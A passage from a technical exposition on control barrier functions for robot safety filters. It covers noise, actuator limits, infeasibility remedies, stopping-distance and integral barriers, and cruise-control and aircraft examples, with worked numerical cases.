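Suppose the cart measures its gap 150 times a second with errors of up to 1 mm. The difference between two successive readings can be wrong by 2 mm, so the estimated speed can be wrong by 0.3 m/s. An acceleration estimated from three successive readings can be wrong by 90 m/s². In the cart's limit u ≤ p²d − 2pv, the speed error alone shifts the permitted acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² if p is 1 per second and by up to 3 m/s² if p is 5.

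Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but delays the speed estimate. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a cart accelerating at 2 m/s² appears 0.1 m/s slower than it is. If the error stayed at that size, a filter with p = 1 per second would bring the cart to rest 20 cm beyond the wall. In general, if the estimate is too low by e, the designer has to add a margin of 2e/p to the gap.

### Changing the barrier function

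Instead of differentiating h repeatedly, a designer can look for a barrier function with a lower relative degree.

For a wheeled robot, one option is to protect a look-ahead point a distance ℓ in front of the axle. This point swings sideways when the robot turns, so its velocity is ve + ℓωn, and both the speed and turn-rate commands appear in the barrier's first derivative. For example, with ℓ = 0.3 m, an obstacle of radius 1 m and a gain of 1 per second, suppose the point is 2 m from the obstacle's centre and the robot is heading 30° to the left of that centre. If the nominal command is 1.5 m/s with no turning, the filter returns 0.88 m/s and a turn away from the obstacle at 0.11 rad/s. With a weight of 10 on changes in speed, it returns 1.01 m/s and 0.84 rad/s.

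The designer has to enlarge the obstacle so that the whole robot, not just the offset point, stays clear of it. Even with the offset, steering has no effect when the robot heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle. Ames and colleagues use an offset point in their model of a small Khepera robot, whose commands are a force and a turning torque. The offset makes both commands appear in the second derivative of the point's position. For a point at the centre of the axle, the torque would not appear until the third derivative.

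Energy-based barriers subtract the robot's kinetic energy E from a multiple of the original barrier function:

h_E = κh − E.

Kinetic energy is never negative, so h_E ≥ 0 implies h ≥ 0. The rate of change of E is the power supplied by the motors and gravity, which depends on the motor torques, so h_E has relative degree one wherever the robot is moving. For a cart of mass m at distance d from a wall, the safe set is ½mv² ≤ κd. On the boundary of this set, the filter requires a constant braking force κ while the cart approaches the wall. When the cart stands still, the command drops out of the barrier condition, which becomes 0 ≥ −α(κd) and always holds in the safe set. The disadvantage is that kinetic energy does not depend on direction, so with κ/m = 2 m/s², a cart 0.5 m from the wall may not exceed 1.4 m/s even when it is backing away.

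Backstepping starts from a speed law that would be safe if the cart could follow it exactly, such as v ≤ pd. It then builds a barrier function that falls as the actual speed exceeds that limit. One form is

h_b = d − max(0, v − pd)²/(2μ),

where μ is a positive constant. If the cart is too fast, the command appears in ḣ_b and the filter can brake. If it is not, the command drops out, and ḣ_b = −v satisfies the barrier condition anyway, provided the decay gain is at least p. With p = 1 per second, a decay gain of 2 per second and μ = 2 m/s², a cart at 2 m and 3 m/s is inside the safe set and has to brake at 2 m/s². The exponential barrier with both rates equal to 1 excludes this state.

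For a higher relative degree, the designer repeats the step, and each new function contains derivatives of the previous control law. Xiao and Belta cite an early version that handled relative degree two for walking robots. In 2019, Ames and colleagues wrote that designing for a relative degree above two was challenging and that nobody had attempted it.

### Filtering a simpler model

Another approach keeps the barrier function h unchanged and applies the filter to a reduced-order model, a simpler description of the robot in which the command is a speed. The filter calculates a safe speed, and a lower-level controller makes the robot follow it. The filter needs only the gradient of h, not its second derivatives or the robot's inertia. Wilkinson and colleagues used this approach on an arm, and Cohen and colleagues used it on a simulated Segway.

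The lower-level controller has to be fast enough. Let the cart's filter output the speed γd when it intervenes, and let the lower-level controller command an acceleration of K times the difference between this speed and the actual one:

u = K(γd − v).

Substituting this into the cart's model gives

d̈ + Kḋ + Kγd = 0.

The poles are real only if K is at least 4γ. If K = 4γ, the command equals the limit set by the exponential barrier with both rates equal to 2γ. With a smaller K, the gap oscillates and the cart hits the wall. For example, with γ = 1 and K = 2 per second, a cart that starts 2 m from the wall at the permitted 2 m/s hits it after 1.6 seconds at 0.4 m/s. With K = 4, the same cart never reaches the wall.

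On a more complicated robot, the designer may know only that the speed error stays below some bound e. For the cart, ḋ is then at least −γd − e, so the gap d can fall to −e/γ but no lower. A margin of e/γ therefore keeps the cart off the wall. With an error of up to 0.1 m/s and a gain γ of 1 per second, the filter should treat the wall as 10 cm closer than it is.

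## When actuator limits leave the program without a solution

The exponential barrier limits the cart's acceleration to u ≤ p²d − 2pv, regardless of how hard the cart can brake. When this limit falls below −2 m/s², the strongest braking permitted, no command can satisfy both constraints, and the filter's program is infeasible. The solver then returns an error, and the software has to send the motors some other command.

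If the brakes had no limit, the cart's program would have a solution in every state. But whether a function qualifies as a control barrier function depends on which commands are permitted, so one that qualifies for a robot with unlimited force may not qualify for the real robot. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, point out that without command limits, any decay function works as long as the relative degree is the same at every state. When commands are limited, the barrier function's validity can depend on the decay function chosen.

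### Barrier authority

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, define the barrier authority as the greatest rate at which permitted commands can raise h:

σ(x) = max over permitted u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u]

If σ is negative, h falls whatever the robot does. Inside the safe set this is acceptable as long as h can fall slowly enough, so a program with one barrier has a solution exactly when

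σ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

On the boundary of the safe set, where α(h) is zero, the authority must be at least zero. Gadginmath and colleagues write that the barrier condition is infeasible wherever σ is zero or less, but this criterion is too strict for the interior.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, describe the same test geometrically. The commands that the motor limits allow usually form a box, and the half-space of commands that satisfy the barrier condition overlaps this box if and only if it contains at least one corner, so checking the corners is enough. In terms of the decay function, the test requires α(h) to be at least −σ.

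The authority depends on the choice of h as well as on the motors. Gadginmath and colleagues calculate it for a pendulum meant to balance upright, with h = c − (angle from upright)² − (angular speed)². The motor's torque limit is 1.5, in units where gravity's greatest torque is 1. The authority is negative when the pendulum leans more than 0.79 rad (45°) from upright and is still moving away. The motor can still bring the pendulum back, since it is stronger than gravity at every angle. But at first h falls even at full torque, because the growing angle lowers h faster than the shrinking speed raises it.

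The authority also limits how fast a robot can return from outside the safe set. In another of the paper's examples, a car travels at 24 m/s, 30 m behind a vehicle moving at 20 m/s. It should keep a gap of 1.8 seconds, or 43.2 m at its speed, so h is −13.2 m. With a wheel force of at most a quarter of the car's weight, h can rise at only 0.70 m/s at the start. The method starts with a tolerance of 13.2 m and shrinks it to zero by a deadline. If the tolerance shrinks at a constant rate, the deadline must be at least 18.79 seconds away, and in simulation the program lost its solution with any shorter deadline. The minimum is this long because the rate is constant. The authority grows as the car slows down, and full braking would restore the gap in about three seconds.

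### Infeasible but safe, feasible but lost

For the cart's exponential barrier, ψ₁ = pd − v replaces h. Its authority is 2 − pv, and the program has a solution when 2 − pv ≥ −p(pd − v).

Suppose p is 1 per second and the cart is 5 m from the wall, approaching at 4 m/s. The filter requires braking at 3 m/s², but the cart can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so the program has no solution. The cart can still stop in time, because it needs only 4 m. If it brakes fully, the program has a solution again after one second, when the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s.

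Now suppose p is 5 per second and the cart is 3.9 m from the wall, moving toward it at 4 m/s. The filter permits any acceleration up to 57.5 m/s², so the program has a solution and the filter passes every command the cart can execute. But the cart needs 4 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. Braking fully at once would reduce the impact speed to 0.6 m/s. But if the nominal command is to coast, the filter first intervenes at 1.6 m, and the program becomes infeasible at 1.5 m. Even if the cart then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 3.1 m/s.

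Checking whether the program has a solution therefore cannot prove that the robot is safe or that it is in danger. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that their own test shows only that a command exists now, and that the controller may still steer the robot to a state where none exists.

Zeng and colleagues attribute infeasibility to a decay rate that is too low, which suggests raising p. With p = 1.3, the program would have a solution at 5 m and 4 m/s. But raising p also enlarges the safe set v ≤ pd, which eventually includes states from which the cart cannot stop in time.

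### A bound on the rate

The filter demands braking of 2pv − p²d. At a given speed, this is greatest at the smallest gap in the safe set, d = v/p, where it equals pv. It also grows with speed, so the worst case is the top speed. The program has a solution throughout the safe set if and only if

p ≤ maximum braking ÷ top speed = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 per second.

The table shows the situation on the edge of the safe set at 5 m/s, where the cart needs 6.25 m to stop.

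| Rate p | Gap on the edge | Braking demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per second | 12.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 0.8 per second | 6.25 m | 4 m/s² |
| 1 per second | 5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 5 per second | 1 m | 25 m/s² |

At values up to 0.8 per second, the cart has enough room to stop from every state in the safe set, although between 0.4 and 0.8 the program may have no solution in some of these states. Above 0.8, some states in the safe set lead to a collision.

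If the two rates of the exponential barrier differ, this bound depends only on the first, p₁, because the demand on the edge is p₁v.

Keeping p at 0.4 makes the cart leave much more room than it needs to stop. The gap must be twice the stopping distance at top speed, and 2.5 m, or ten times the stopping distance, at 1 m/s. A barrier function designed around the braking limit can avoid this.

### Conflicts between barriers

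Two barriers can also leave the program without a solution even when each is feasible alone. Suppose the speed-commanded cart is 1 m from the wall and a truck follows 1 m behind it at a steady 3 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, the wall's barrier limits the cart to 1 m/s. The truck's barrier requires the gap behind the cart to shrink at no more than 1 m/s, so the cart must drive at 2 m/s or faster. A stronger motor would not help, because the space between the truck and the wall shrinks at 3 m/s whatever the cart does.

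Other conflicts come from the design. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with the cart's dynamics, five barriers and acceleration limits of ±2. In the cart's terms, one barrier function is d − v and another is d + 3v + 5, which limits how fast the cart may back away from the wall. At 3.5 m and 1.75 m/s, with a decay gain of 0.3 for both, the first requires braking of at least 1.2 m/s², while the second allows at most 0.8 m/s².

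The cart is not backing away, and its brakes could supply either value. But braking lowers d + 3v + 5, and the low gain limits how fast this function can fall, even when it is far above zero. The conflict disappears once the common gain is at least 7/19, or about 0.37.

### Feasibility tests for linear systems

A designer wants to find such states before the robot runs. The 2026 tests add up the constraints with non-negative weights, chosen so that the command cancels. This leaves an inequality in the state alone, and if it fails, no command satisfies all the constraints. For the cart, combining u ≤ p²d − 2pv with u ≥ −2 gives −2 ≤ p²d − 2pv. For linear constraints, the converse also holds by Farkas' lemma, so if every inequality obtained this way is true, some command satisfies all the constraints.

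Mousavi and colleagues write out these inequalities for linear models with linear barrier functions. They group the constraints that restrict the command along the same direction. In each group, the largest lower bound must not exceed the smallest upper bound. If the motor limits can be checked separately for each direction, each comparison is linear in the state, so the states in which the program has a solution form a region with flat faces. They then check whether the whole safe set lies inside this region by solving a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints.

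The original design with five barriers fails the test because, at a gap of 3 m and a speed of 2.8 m/s, it requires braking at 2.6 m/s². The redesign lowers the first-level rates of the two position barriers to 0.5, which shrinks the safe set and excludes such states. With a common final gain of 0.4, just above 7/19, the program has a solution throughout the smaller set, and the motion stays in it.

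Raising the final gain cannot fix every design, because the gain multiplies a term that is zero on the edge of the safe set. Mousavi and colleagues give a criterion for whether a workable final gain exists. For the cart's exponential barrier, the criterion gives the same bound as before, p₁ ≤ 0.4.

They also simulated an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The three limits produce six constraints on two commands, one for the ailerons and one for the rudder. The sideslip and load constraints act along the same direction, so the filter needs no solver and only has to find two intervals and clamp a value to each. The load limit was 0.008 g. The full filter kept the load to 0.00771 g and also met the other two limits, while a comparison filter without the load limit let the load reach 0.00975 g. The proof covers the linear model, but the simulation used a nonlinear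 one.

*Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking* (Yoon, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a feasibility test for a governor, which changes the reference that a tracking controller follows rather than changing the motor command. The test solves one linear program for each basic way of cancelling the command. It passes if and only if the governor has a solution at every state in the chosen set.

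The F-4 fighter model passes the test, but at a roll rate of 15° per second it can sustain a sideways load of at most 0.0178 g within all limits. The governor therefore reduced the commanded load of 0.0312 g. The X-29A, an unstable aircraft, passes only narrowly, because holding its maximum pitch rate of 16° per second takes 5.967° of elevator and the limit is 6°. With a tighter elevator limit, the program becomes unsolvable and the aircraft then violates its limits.

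### A finite-step algorithm for limited actuators

A solver error during operation does not prove that the program is infeasible, because a general-purpose solver can also fail for numerical reasons. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, distinguish infeasibility from numerical failure for programs with one barrier, a minimum and maximum for each actuator, and one weight per actuator in the cost. They first calculate the barrier authority by setting every actuator to whichever limit raises h faster. If the authority is too small, no command within the actuator limits can satisfy the barrier constraint.

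If a solution exists, the algorithm starts at the nominal command and shifts all actuators in the direction that raises h, each in proportion to its effect divided by its weight. An actuator that reaches its limit stays there, and the others supply the rest of the required change.

The two-joint arm beside the wall shows why this redistribution matters. Without joint limits, the filter with equal weights slows the shoulder from 1 to 0.20 rad/s and the elbow from 1 to 0.60 rad/s, so the hand approaches the wall at the permitted 0.4 m/s. Suppose the shoulder can slow only to 0.5 rad/s within this cycle. If the software raises only the shoulder's command to 0.5 rad/s, the hand approaches at 0.64 m/s and violates the barrier condition. The algorithm instead holds the shoulder at 0.5 rad/s and stops the elbow, which brings the approach speed to 0.4 m/s. If the elbow could slow only to 0.2 rad/s,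 the hand would approach at 0.48 m/s at best, and the program would be infeasible.

The algorithm processes at most n events for n actuators, or 2n if the nominal command itself exceeds the limits. Clipping the command to the limits first would save steps but can change the answer. Suppose two actuators have limits of ±1, their sum may not exceed 0.5, and the nominal command is (3, 0). The closest permitted command is (1, −0.5). Clipping first gives (1, 0), which the filter then changes to (0.75, −0.25). This command is also safe but further from the nominal one.

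Autenrieb and colleagues tested the method on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 actuators. It solved all 1,920 feasible problems and correctly identified the other 640 as infeasible. A standard interior-point solver failed on seven feasible problems, all close to the limit of what the actuators could deliver. With 32 actuators, the method took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time two standard solvers took.

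In a simulated flight, the pilot's reference rose to an angle of attack of 0.39 rad, above the limit of 0.24 rad. The aircraft reached 0.412 rad without the filter but stayed within the limit at every recorded instant with it, and all 2,200 of the filter's programs had a solution. Autenrieb and colleagues stress that solving one program does not guarantee that the next has a solution, or that the aircraft stays safe between control cycles.

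### Clipping the command

When no solution exists, the simplest response is to apply the permitted command that comes closest to satisfying the barrier condition, which is the one that gives the highest ḣ at that instant. For the cart, this is full braking. With several actuators, the command sets each one to whichever of its limits raises h faster. However, the proof of forward invariance no longer applies.

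Clipping can cause a collision that the brakes could have prevented. Suppose p is 1 per second, the cart is 6.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s, and its nominal command is to keep accelerating. The program has no solution, so the cart brakes fully. Continued full braking would stop it 25 cm from the wall. But the program has a solution again when the cart is 0.71 m from the wall and moving at 1.35 m/s. By then the cart has left the safe set, and the filter eases the brakes. The cart hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at 0.2 m/s.

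### Adding a slack variable

A slack variable δ in the barrier condition,

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) − δ,

gives the program a solution in every state, provided δ may be as large as necessary. If the cost includes ½wδ², the program also breaks the barrier condition when it could have met it. At 5 m and 3 m/s, with p = 1 per second, the cart must brake at 1 m/s². If the nominal command is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the program with w = 1 lets the cart coast, and with w = 100 it brakes at 0.98 m/s². A cost proportional to δ itself avoids this if the weight is high enough, and the program then uses slack only where no solution exists without it.

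The remaining guarantee depends on how large δ becomes. If δ never exceeds s and the decay gain is γ, h can fall to −s/γ but no lower. For the exponential barrier with both rates equal to p, the bound is −s/p². With p = 1 per second and a slack of up to 0.1 m/s², the cart could go up to 10 cm beyond the wall.

Slack lets the program return a command when its constraints conflict, but the actuator may still lack the force to keep the system within its limits. Yoon and colleagues simulate a system whose output and command must both stay between −1 and 1. From one starting state the program has no solution, and when they relax its constraints, the output leaves its limits after 0.437 time units. They show that no permitted command could have prevented this. Their design procedure restores feasibility only by widening the command limits by a factor of 5.84, which would require a much stronger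 actuator.

### Letting the decay gain vary

Instead of adding slack, Zeng and colleagues multiply the decay function by a factor ω, which the program chooses along with the command:

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −ωα(h)

The objective penalises deviations of ω from a preferred value ω₀. As Zeng (2022) explains in *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions*, this optimal-decay method spares the designer from tuning α by hand, which becomes difficult for complicated dynamics. Strictly inside the safe set, α(h) is positive, so a large enough ω always gives the program a solution.

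For the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s, with p = 1 per second and ω applied to the second level of the barrier, the condition is u ≤ ω − 4. It has a solution when ω is at least 2. If the nominal command is to coast, ω₀ is 1 and both terms in the cost have equal weight, the optimal ω is 2.5 and the cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s². If the ω term has at least twice the weight of the other term, the cart brakes fully.

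On the edge of the safe set, ω multiplies zero, so unlike slack it does not weaken the condition there. The robot therefore stays in the safe set as long as the program also has a solution on the edge and the usual premises hold. Ong and colleagues note that the original work did not settle whether the program has a solution on the edge or whether the filtered command is continuous. For robots without command limits, they prove that the method works if drift alone makes h increase at every point on the edge where the command has no effect on h.

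This result helps where the command loses its effect inside the safe set. With the exponential barrier for the one-joint arm beneath the ceiling, the program has no solution when the arm swings through its lowest point at 2 rad/s, but it has one if ω is about 2.7 or more.

With command limits, the authority must be zero or more everywhere on the edge, which for the cart again means p ≤ 0.4. With p = 1, a cart that starts 6.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s reaches the edge after 0.63 seconds even under full braking. There it is 3.7 m from the wall, still moving at 3.7 m/s, and the condition requires braking at 3.7 m/s² for every value of ω.

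### Switching to a fallback

A fallback is a separate controller that takes over and brings the robot to a safe state, such as a standstill. The cart's fallback brakes fully until the cart stops. Starting at 6.5 m and 5 m/s, the cart stops 25 cm from the wall because the filter cannot release the brakes early. The guarantee now depends on the fallback, which keeps the cart safe if d ≥ v²/4 when it takes over.

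If the software switches as soon as the program has no solution, p determines whether the switch comes in time. When p is at most 0.8 per second, every state in the safe set leaves room to brake, so the fallback always succeeds. With p = 5, a cart coasting at 4 m/s switches with 1.5 m left, although it needs almost 4 m to stop. To be safe with any p, the software has to check whether the fallback would still succeed and switch before it would fail.

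## Barriers built to respect actuator limits

The cart can stop before the wall from every state with d ≥ v²/4. A designer can therefore use the distance it has to spare as the barrier function:

h = d − v²/(2a),

where a is the maximum braking. This is the stopping-distance barrier. For the cart, a is 2 m/s² and h is d − v²/4, the gap that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. A cart that stands still or backs away needs no room to stop, so for v ≤ 0 the designer sets h = d.

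### Why full braking always satisfies the condition

While the cart approaches the wall,

ḣ = −v − (v/a)u = −v(1 + u/a).

When the cart moves forward, full braking (u = −a) makes the bracket zero, so ḣ = 0. This satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) for any decay function, because α(h) ≥ 0 inside the safe set. When the cart stands still or backs away, ḣ = −v ≥ 0 whatever the command. Every state in the safe set therefore has a permitted command that meets the barrier condition. The safe set is also the cart's viability kernel, so no larger safe set is possible.

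With a linear decay function, the filter limits the acceleration to u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). The table compares this limit, for a gain of 1 per second, with the limits from two exponential barriers. Values are in m/s².

| Gap and speed | Stopping distance | Exponential, p = 0.4 | Exponential, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 5 m/s | −0.5 | outside safe set | 0 |
| 6.5 m, 5 m/s | −1.9 | outside safe set | −3.5 (no solution) |
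| 5 m, 4 m/s | −1.5 | outside safe set | −3 (no solution) |
| 4 m, 1 m/s | 5.5 | −0.16 | 2 |

Only the stopping-distance barrier admits all four states without requiring braking beyond 2 m/s².

A cart on the edge of the safe set brakes fully until it stops at the wall, with d = 0 and v = 0. There ḣ no longer depends on the command u, so the filter allows any command, including one to drive forwards. The limit on u jumps from −2 m/s² to no limit, which violates the theorem's assumption that the controller is Lipschitz. In practice, a designer can measure the gap from a line slightly in front of the wall and add a rule that holds the cart in place once it reaches that line.

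The braking figure must also be reliable. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², a cart on the edge of the safe set at 5 m/s hits the wall at 2.5 m/s.

The 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues uses a two-sided version to keep a car in its lane. The car's centre must stay within 0.9 m of the middle of the lane, and its sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. The barrier function is the distance left before the car reaches the 0.9 m limit on the side it is drifting towards, minus the distance needed to stop the drift. It permits a drift of up to 2.3 m/s in the middle of the lane, but only 1.5 m/s when the car is 0.5 m off centre and moving outwards. In a simulation on a curved road at 27.7 m/s, the car stayed within both limits. The paper also proves that the car's heading error and turn rate stay bounded if the road's curvature is bounded, so no hidden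 part of the state can grow without limit, unlike in the balanced broom example.

### The cruise control study

In adaptive cruise control the obstacle moves and the required gap depends on speed. Ames and colleagues model the two cars as points on a line:

Ḋ = v_l − v_f, v̇_f = (u − F_r)/M, v̇_l = a_L.

Here D is the gap, v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and lead cars, u is the follower's wheel force, and M is its mass of 1,650 kg. The drag F_r is small, slowing the car by only 0.14 m/s² at 22 m/s. The filter cannot control the lead car's acceleration a_L. The wheel force, whether driving or braking, may not exceed a quarter of the follower's weight, which limits braking to 0.25 g, or 2.45 m/s².

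As in the 2014 study, the safety rule requires a gap in metres of at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, a headway of 1.8 seconds: D ≥ 1.8v_f. If the designer ignores the force limit, h = D − 1.8v_f is a valid barrier function of relative degree one. But suppose the follower drives at 22 m/s, 39.6 m behind a car at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks at 12 m/s, so the follower must brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s², or 0.68 g, to keep h from falling. Braking at 0.25 g, it can keep h from falling only if it is at most 4.4 m/s faster than the lead car.

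Ames and colleagues therefore calculate the gap the follower needs if the lead car brakes at its own limit, here also 0.25 g, until it stops. The follower's best response is to brake fully too. For each later moment, they add the distance the follower has gained on the lead car to the headway required at the follower's reduced speed. The largest of these sums is the gap needed now, and the optimal barrier function is D minus this gap.

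In the example, the gap exceeds the required headway by the least after 7.2 seconds. By then the follower has slowed to 4.4 m/s and travelled 94.70 m, and the lead car has stopped after travelling 20.39 m. The headway rule requires a gap of 7.95 m at that moment, so the initial gap must be 94.70 − 20.39 + 7.95 = 82.26 m.

The conservative barrier leaves out the reduction in speed and requires the headway for the initial speed throughout, which gives a much simpler formula. In this case the required gap is

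1.8v_f + (v_f² − v_l²)/(2 × 2.45).

| Barrier | Required gap | If both cars brake at 0.25 g |
|---|---|---|
| Headway rule without force limits | 39.6 m | collision after 3.3 s |
| Optimal | 82.3 m | 4.0 m left at standstill |
| Conservative | 117.9 m | 39.6 m left at standstill |

The optimal barrier is optimal only for the model without drag, but leaving drag out is safe because drag helps the follower brake. The assumption about how hard the lead car brakes is riskier. If the lead car brakes at 0.8 g, a follower that starts 82.3 m behind and never exceeds 0.25 g hits it at about 7 m/s. In this study, however, 0.25 g is partly a comfort limit, and a real car could brake harder in an emergency.

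In the simulations, the follower started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car at 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s. The filter that ignored force limits kept the headway but exceeded 0.25 g. With either force-based barrier, the follower gained speed more slowly, braked earlier, and met the headway rule and the force limit throughout. The optimal barrier let it follow more closely than the conservative one. Ames and colleagues also found that zeroing barriers gave a smoother wheel force than reciprocal ones, probably because the slope of a reciprocal barrier is unbounded near the edge of the safe set.

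These formulas exist because the best evasive manoeuvre is obvious and the resulting motion is easy to calculate. The 2017 paper left open how to find such functions for more general systems.

### Input-constrained barriers

One general method trims the safe set step by step. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, start with b₀ = h and define

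bᵢ₊₁ = min over permitted u of [ḃᵢ] + αᵢ(bᵢ).

Each bᵢ takes the minimum over the permitted commands, which is the worst case, so it depends only on the state. After N steps, the designer keeps the states where b₀, …, b_N are all zero or more. If each of these states has a permitted command that meets the barrier condition for b_N, then b_N is an input-constrained control barrier function. By the theorem, any Lipschitz controller that meets this condition and stays within the motor limits makes the trimmed set forward invariant.

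The proof concerns the edge of the trimmed set. Where bᵢ is zero for some i below N, bᵢ₊₁ is still zero or more, which by definition means that no permitted command can make bᵢ fall. The filter has to choose the right command only where b_N is zero. If b_N is positive throughout the trimmed set, there are no such points, and no permitted command can take the system out of the set.

Agrawal and Panagou illustrate the underlying problem with an unstable system, ẋ = x + u, in which u must lie between −1 and 1 and x may not exceed 2. At x = 2 the state grows at a rate of at least 1 under every command, so h = 2 − x is not a valid barrier function. One step of the construction with α₀(h) = kh gives

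b₁ = −x − 1 + k(2 − x).

With k = 2 this is 3 − 3x, so the set contains the states up to x = 1. This choice is valid because u = −1 stops x from growing anywhere in the set. No valid set can be larger, because above x = 1 no permitted command stops x from growing. With k = 1 the set ends at 0.5, and with k = 5 it extends to 1.5 and fails the check. The method can check whether a choice of decay functions is valid, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

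For the cart with h = d, the command does not appear in ḣ, so the worst and best commands give the same b₁, and the first step is the same as for an ordinary high-order barrier. With a decay function of 2√d, where d is in metres, b₁ = 2√d − v. This is nonnegative exactly when d ≥ v²/4, so the construction still recovers the stopping-distance set. However, the square root has an infinite slope at the wall, so the method's smoothness assumptions fail there.

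The online computation is close to that of an ordinary filter, since the program contains only the condition for b_N and the motor limits. The formulas for b_N and its derivatives can be long, and Agrawal and Panagou used symbolic algebra and automatic differentiation to produce them. Checking b_N before the robot runs is harder, because the designer has to search the trimmed set for the state where the best command leaves the smallest margin. This problem is generally nonconvex, so a standard solver may return a local minimum and miss a worse state.

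Agrawal and Panagou tried the method on the cruise control problem with a lead car at constant speed. They used two steps with arbitrarily chosen decay functions, and the smallest margin in the check was 2.33, which is positive as required. The comparison filter enforced the plain headway barrier and clipped the command to 0.25 g. It began braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and then violated the headway rule. The input-constrained filter began braking at 2.9 seconds and kept to the rule.

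In their second simulation, which has five state variables, a 1,000 kg spacecraft approaches a rotating target from 100 m to 3 m. Its thrust is limited to 250 N, and it must stay within 10° of the docking axis. The program solved for the last decay gain along with the thrust, much as the optimal-decay method does, and the spacecraft completed the approach within both limits.

### Integral barriers

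Another approach makes the command part of the state, as the filtered barriers for smooth commands do. Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, let the command change at the rate

u̇ = φ(x, u, t) + w.

The nominal controller supplies φ, for example a rate that moves u towards the nominal command. The filter chooses the smallest correction w that meets the barrier condition. Barrier functions may now depend on u as well as x, so a limit on the command can be treated as another barrier. For one barrier, the optimization problem has a closed-form solution, so the filter needs very little online computation. The method also works for models in which the command enters through a square or a sine, because w always enters linearly.

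Suppose the cart's acceleration u must stay between −2 and 2 m/s². The barrier for this limit is h_u = 4 − u², and its condition is −2uw ≥ −γ_u(4 − u²), where w is the rate of change of u. If the cart is already braking at 1.9 m/s² and γ_u is 1 per second, the braking may increase by only about 0.1 m/s² per second. The condition keeps the command within its limits, but it also delays the approach to full braking.

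A barrier function h_x that depends only on the state needs an extended barrier, built like the first level of an exponential barrier:

h_e = ḣ_x + γh_x.

As before, both functions must start at zero or more. For the cart's stopping-distance barrier at 5 m and 4 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the cart must already be braking at 1.5 m/s² or more. The integral filter therefore does not cover a cart in that state with its brakes off.

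The 2020 paper proves safety for a single integral barrier. For state and command limits together, it guarantees safety only if the program has a solution, and a poor choice of h_x can leave the program without one. Suppose h_x = d − v, γ = 1, and the cart is braking fully at d = 8 m and v = 5 m/s. Then h_e is zero and falls at a rate of 1 unless the braking increases, which the limit in h_u does not allow. The program therefore has no solution, even though the cart needs only 6.25 m to stop.

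This conflict disappears when h_x is the stopping-distance barrier. While the cart approaches the wall, the extended barrier allows any w up to at least −(2 − b)(γ − b/v), where b = −u is the current braking. The command limit requires w to be at least −γ_u(2 − b)(1/b + ½). Since b is at most 2, the factor (1/b + ½) is at least 1, so the two bounds are compatible whenever γ_u is at least γ.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, give a general test for two such constraints, written as

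b_eᵀw ≥ a_e and b_uᵀw ≥ a_u.

When b_e and b_u are non-zero and do not point in opposite directions, some w always satisfies both. When they do point in opposite directions, a solution exists exactly if

a_e/‖b_e‖ + a_u/‖b_u‖ ≤ 0.

If either vector is zero, its constraint must hold regardless of w. For the cart at 8 m, the sum is 1, so the test fails.

Kiss and colleagues also handle commands that take effect only after a delay τ. At each cycle, the filter starts from the measured state, simulates the model forward by τ using the commands it has already sent, and evaluates the barriers at the predicted state. The new command will act from that state, and the predicted state obeys the same equations as a robot without delay, so the earlier proof still applies. The commands already sent must keep the robot safe until the new one takes effect, because the filter can no longer change them. The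 method adds one short simulation per cycle.

They again test cruise control, with a delay of 1.2 seconds. The follower drives at 20 m/s, 105 m behind a car at a steady 14 m/s, and wants to reach 24 m/s. It may brake at 1.96 m/s² at most. The required gap is the sum of 1.8 seconds of headway, the distance needed to match the lead car's speed, and 3 m, which comes to 48 m at the starting speeds. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the gap rule and the acceleration limit. With the prediction, the acceleration was the same as without delay, but 1.2 seconds later, and the follower met both limits.

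The prediction depends on knowing the delay. When the software used an incorrect delay of 0.6 seconds, the follower broke the gap rule. Kiss and colleagues then tightened each barrier condition by a margin that is largest near the edge of the safe set and shrinks further inside. With the margin, both limits held despite the wrong delay. The proof covers errors up to a size determined by the margin at the edge. For larger errors, it guarantees only that the state stays in an enlarged set. Adding the margin can also make two compatible constraints conflict, so the designer has to repeat the compatibility test. For the cruise control example, Kiss and colleagues argue that the stopping-distance term shrinks the region of possible conflict, but they do not prove that no conflict occurs.

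Another way to prevent conflicts is to merge all the barriers into one. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, also turn the command limits into barriers by making the command part of the state. They then combine these with the safety barriers through a soft minimum, a smooth approximation of the smallest of several values. The filter enforces a single constraint, and they prove that their program always has a solution. The guarantee covers the safe set of the combined function. They demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot.

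### Value functions from reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set directly. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is zero or more exactly in the allowed set, such as the gap to the wall. The value function is

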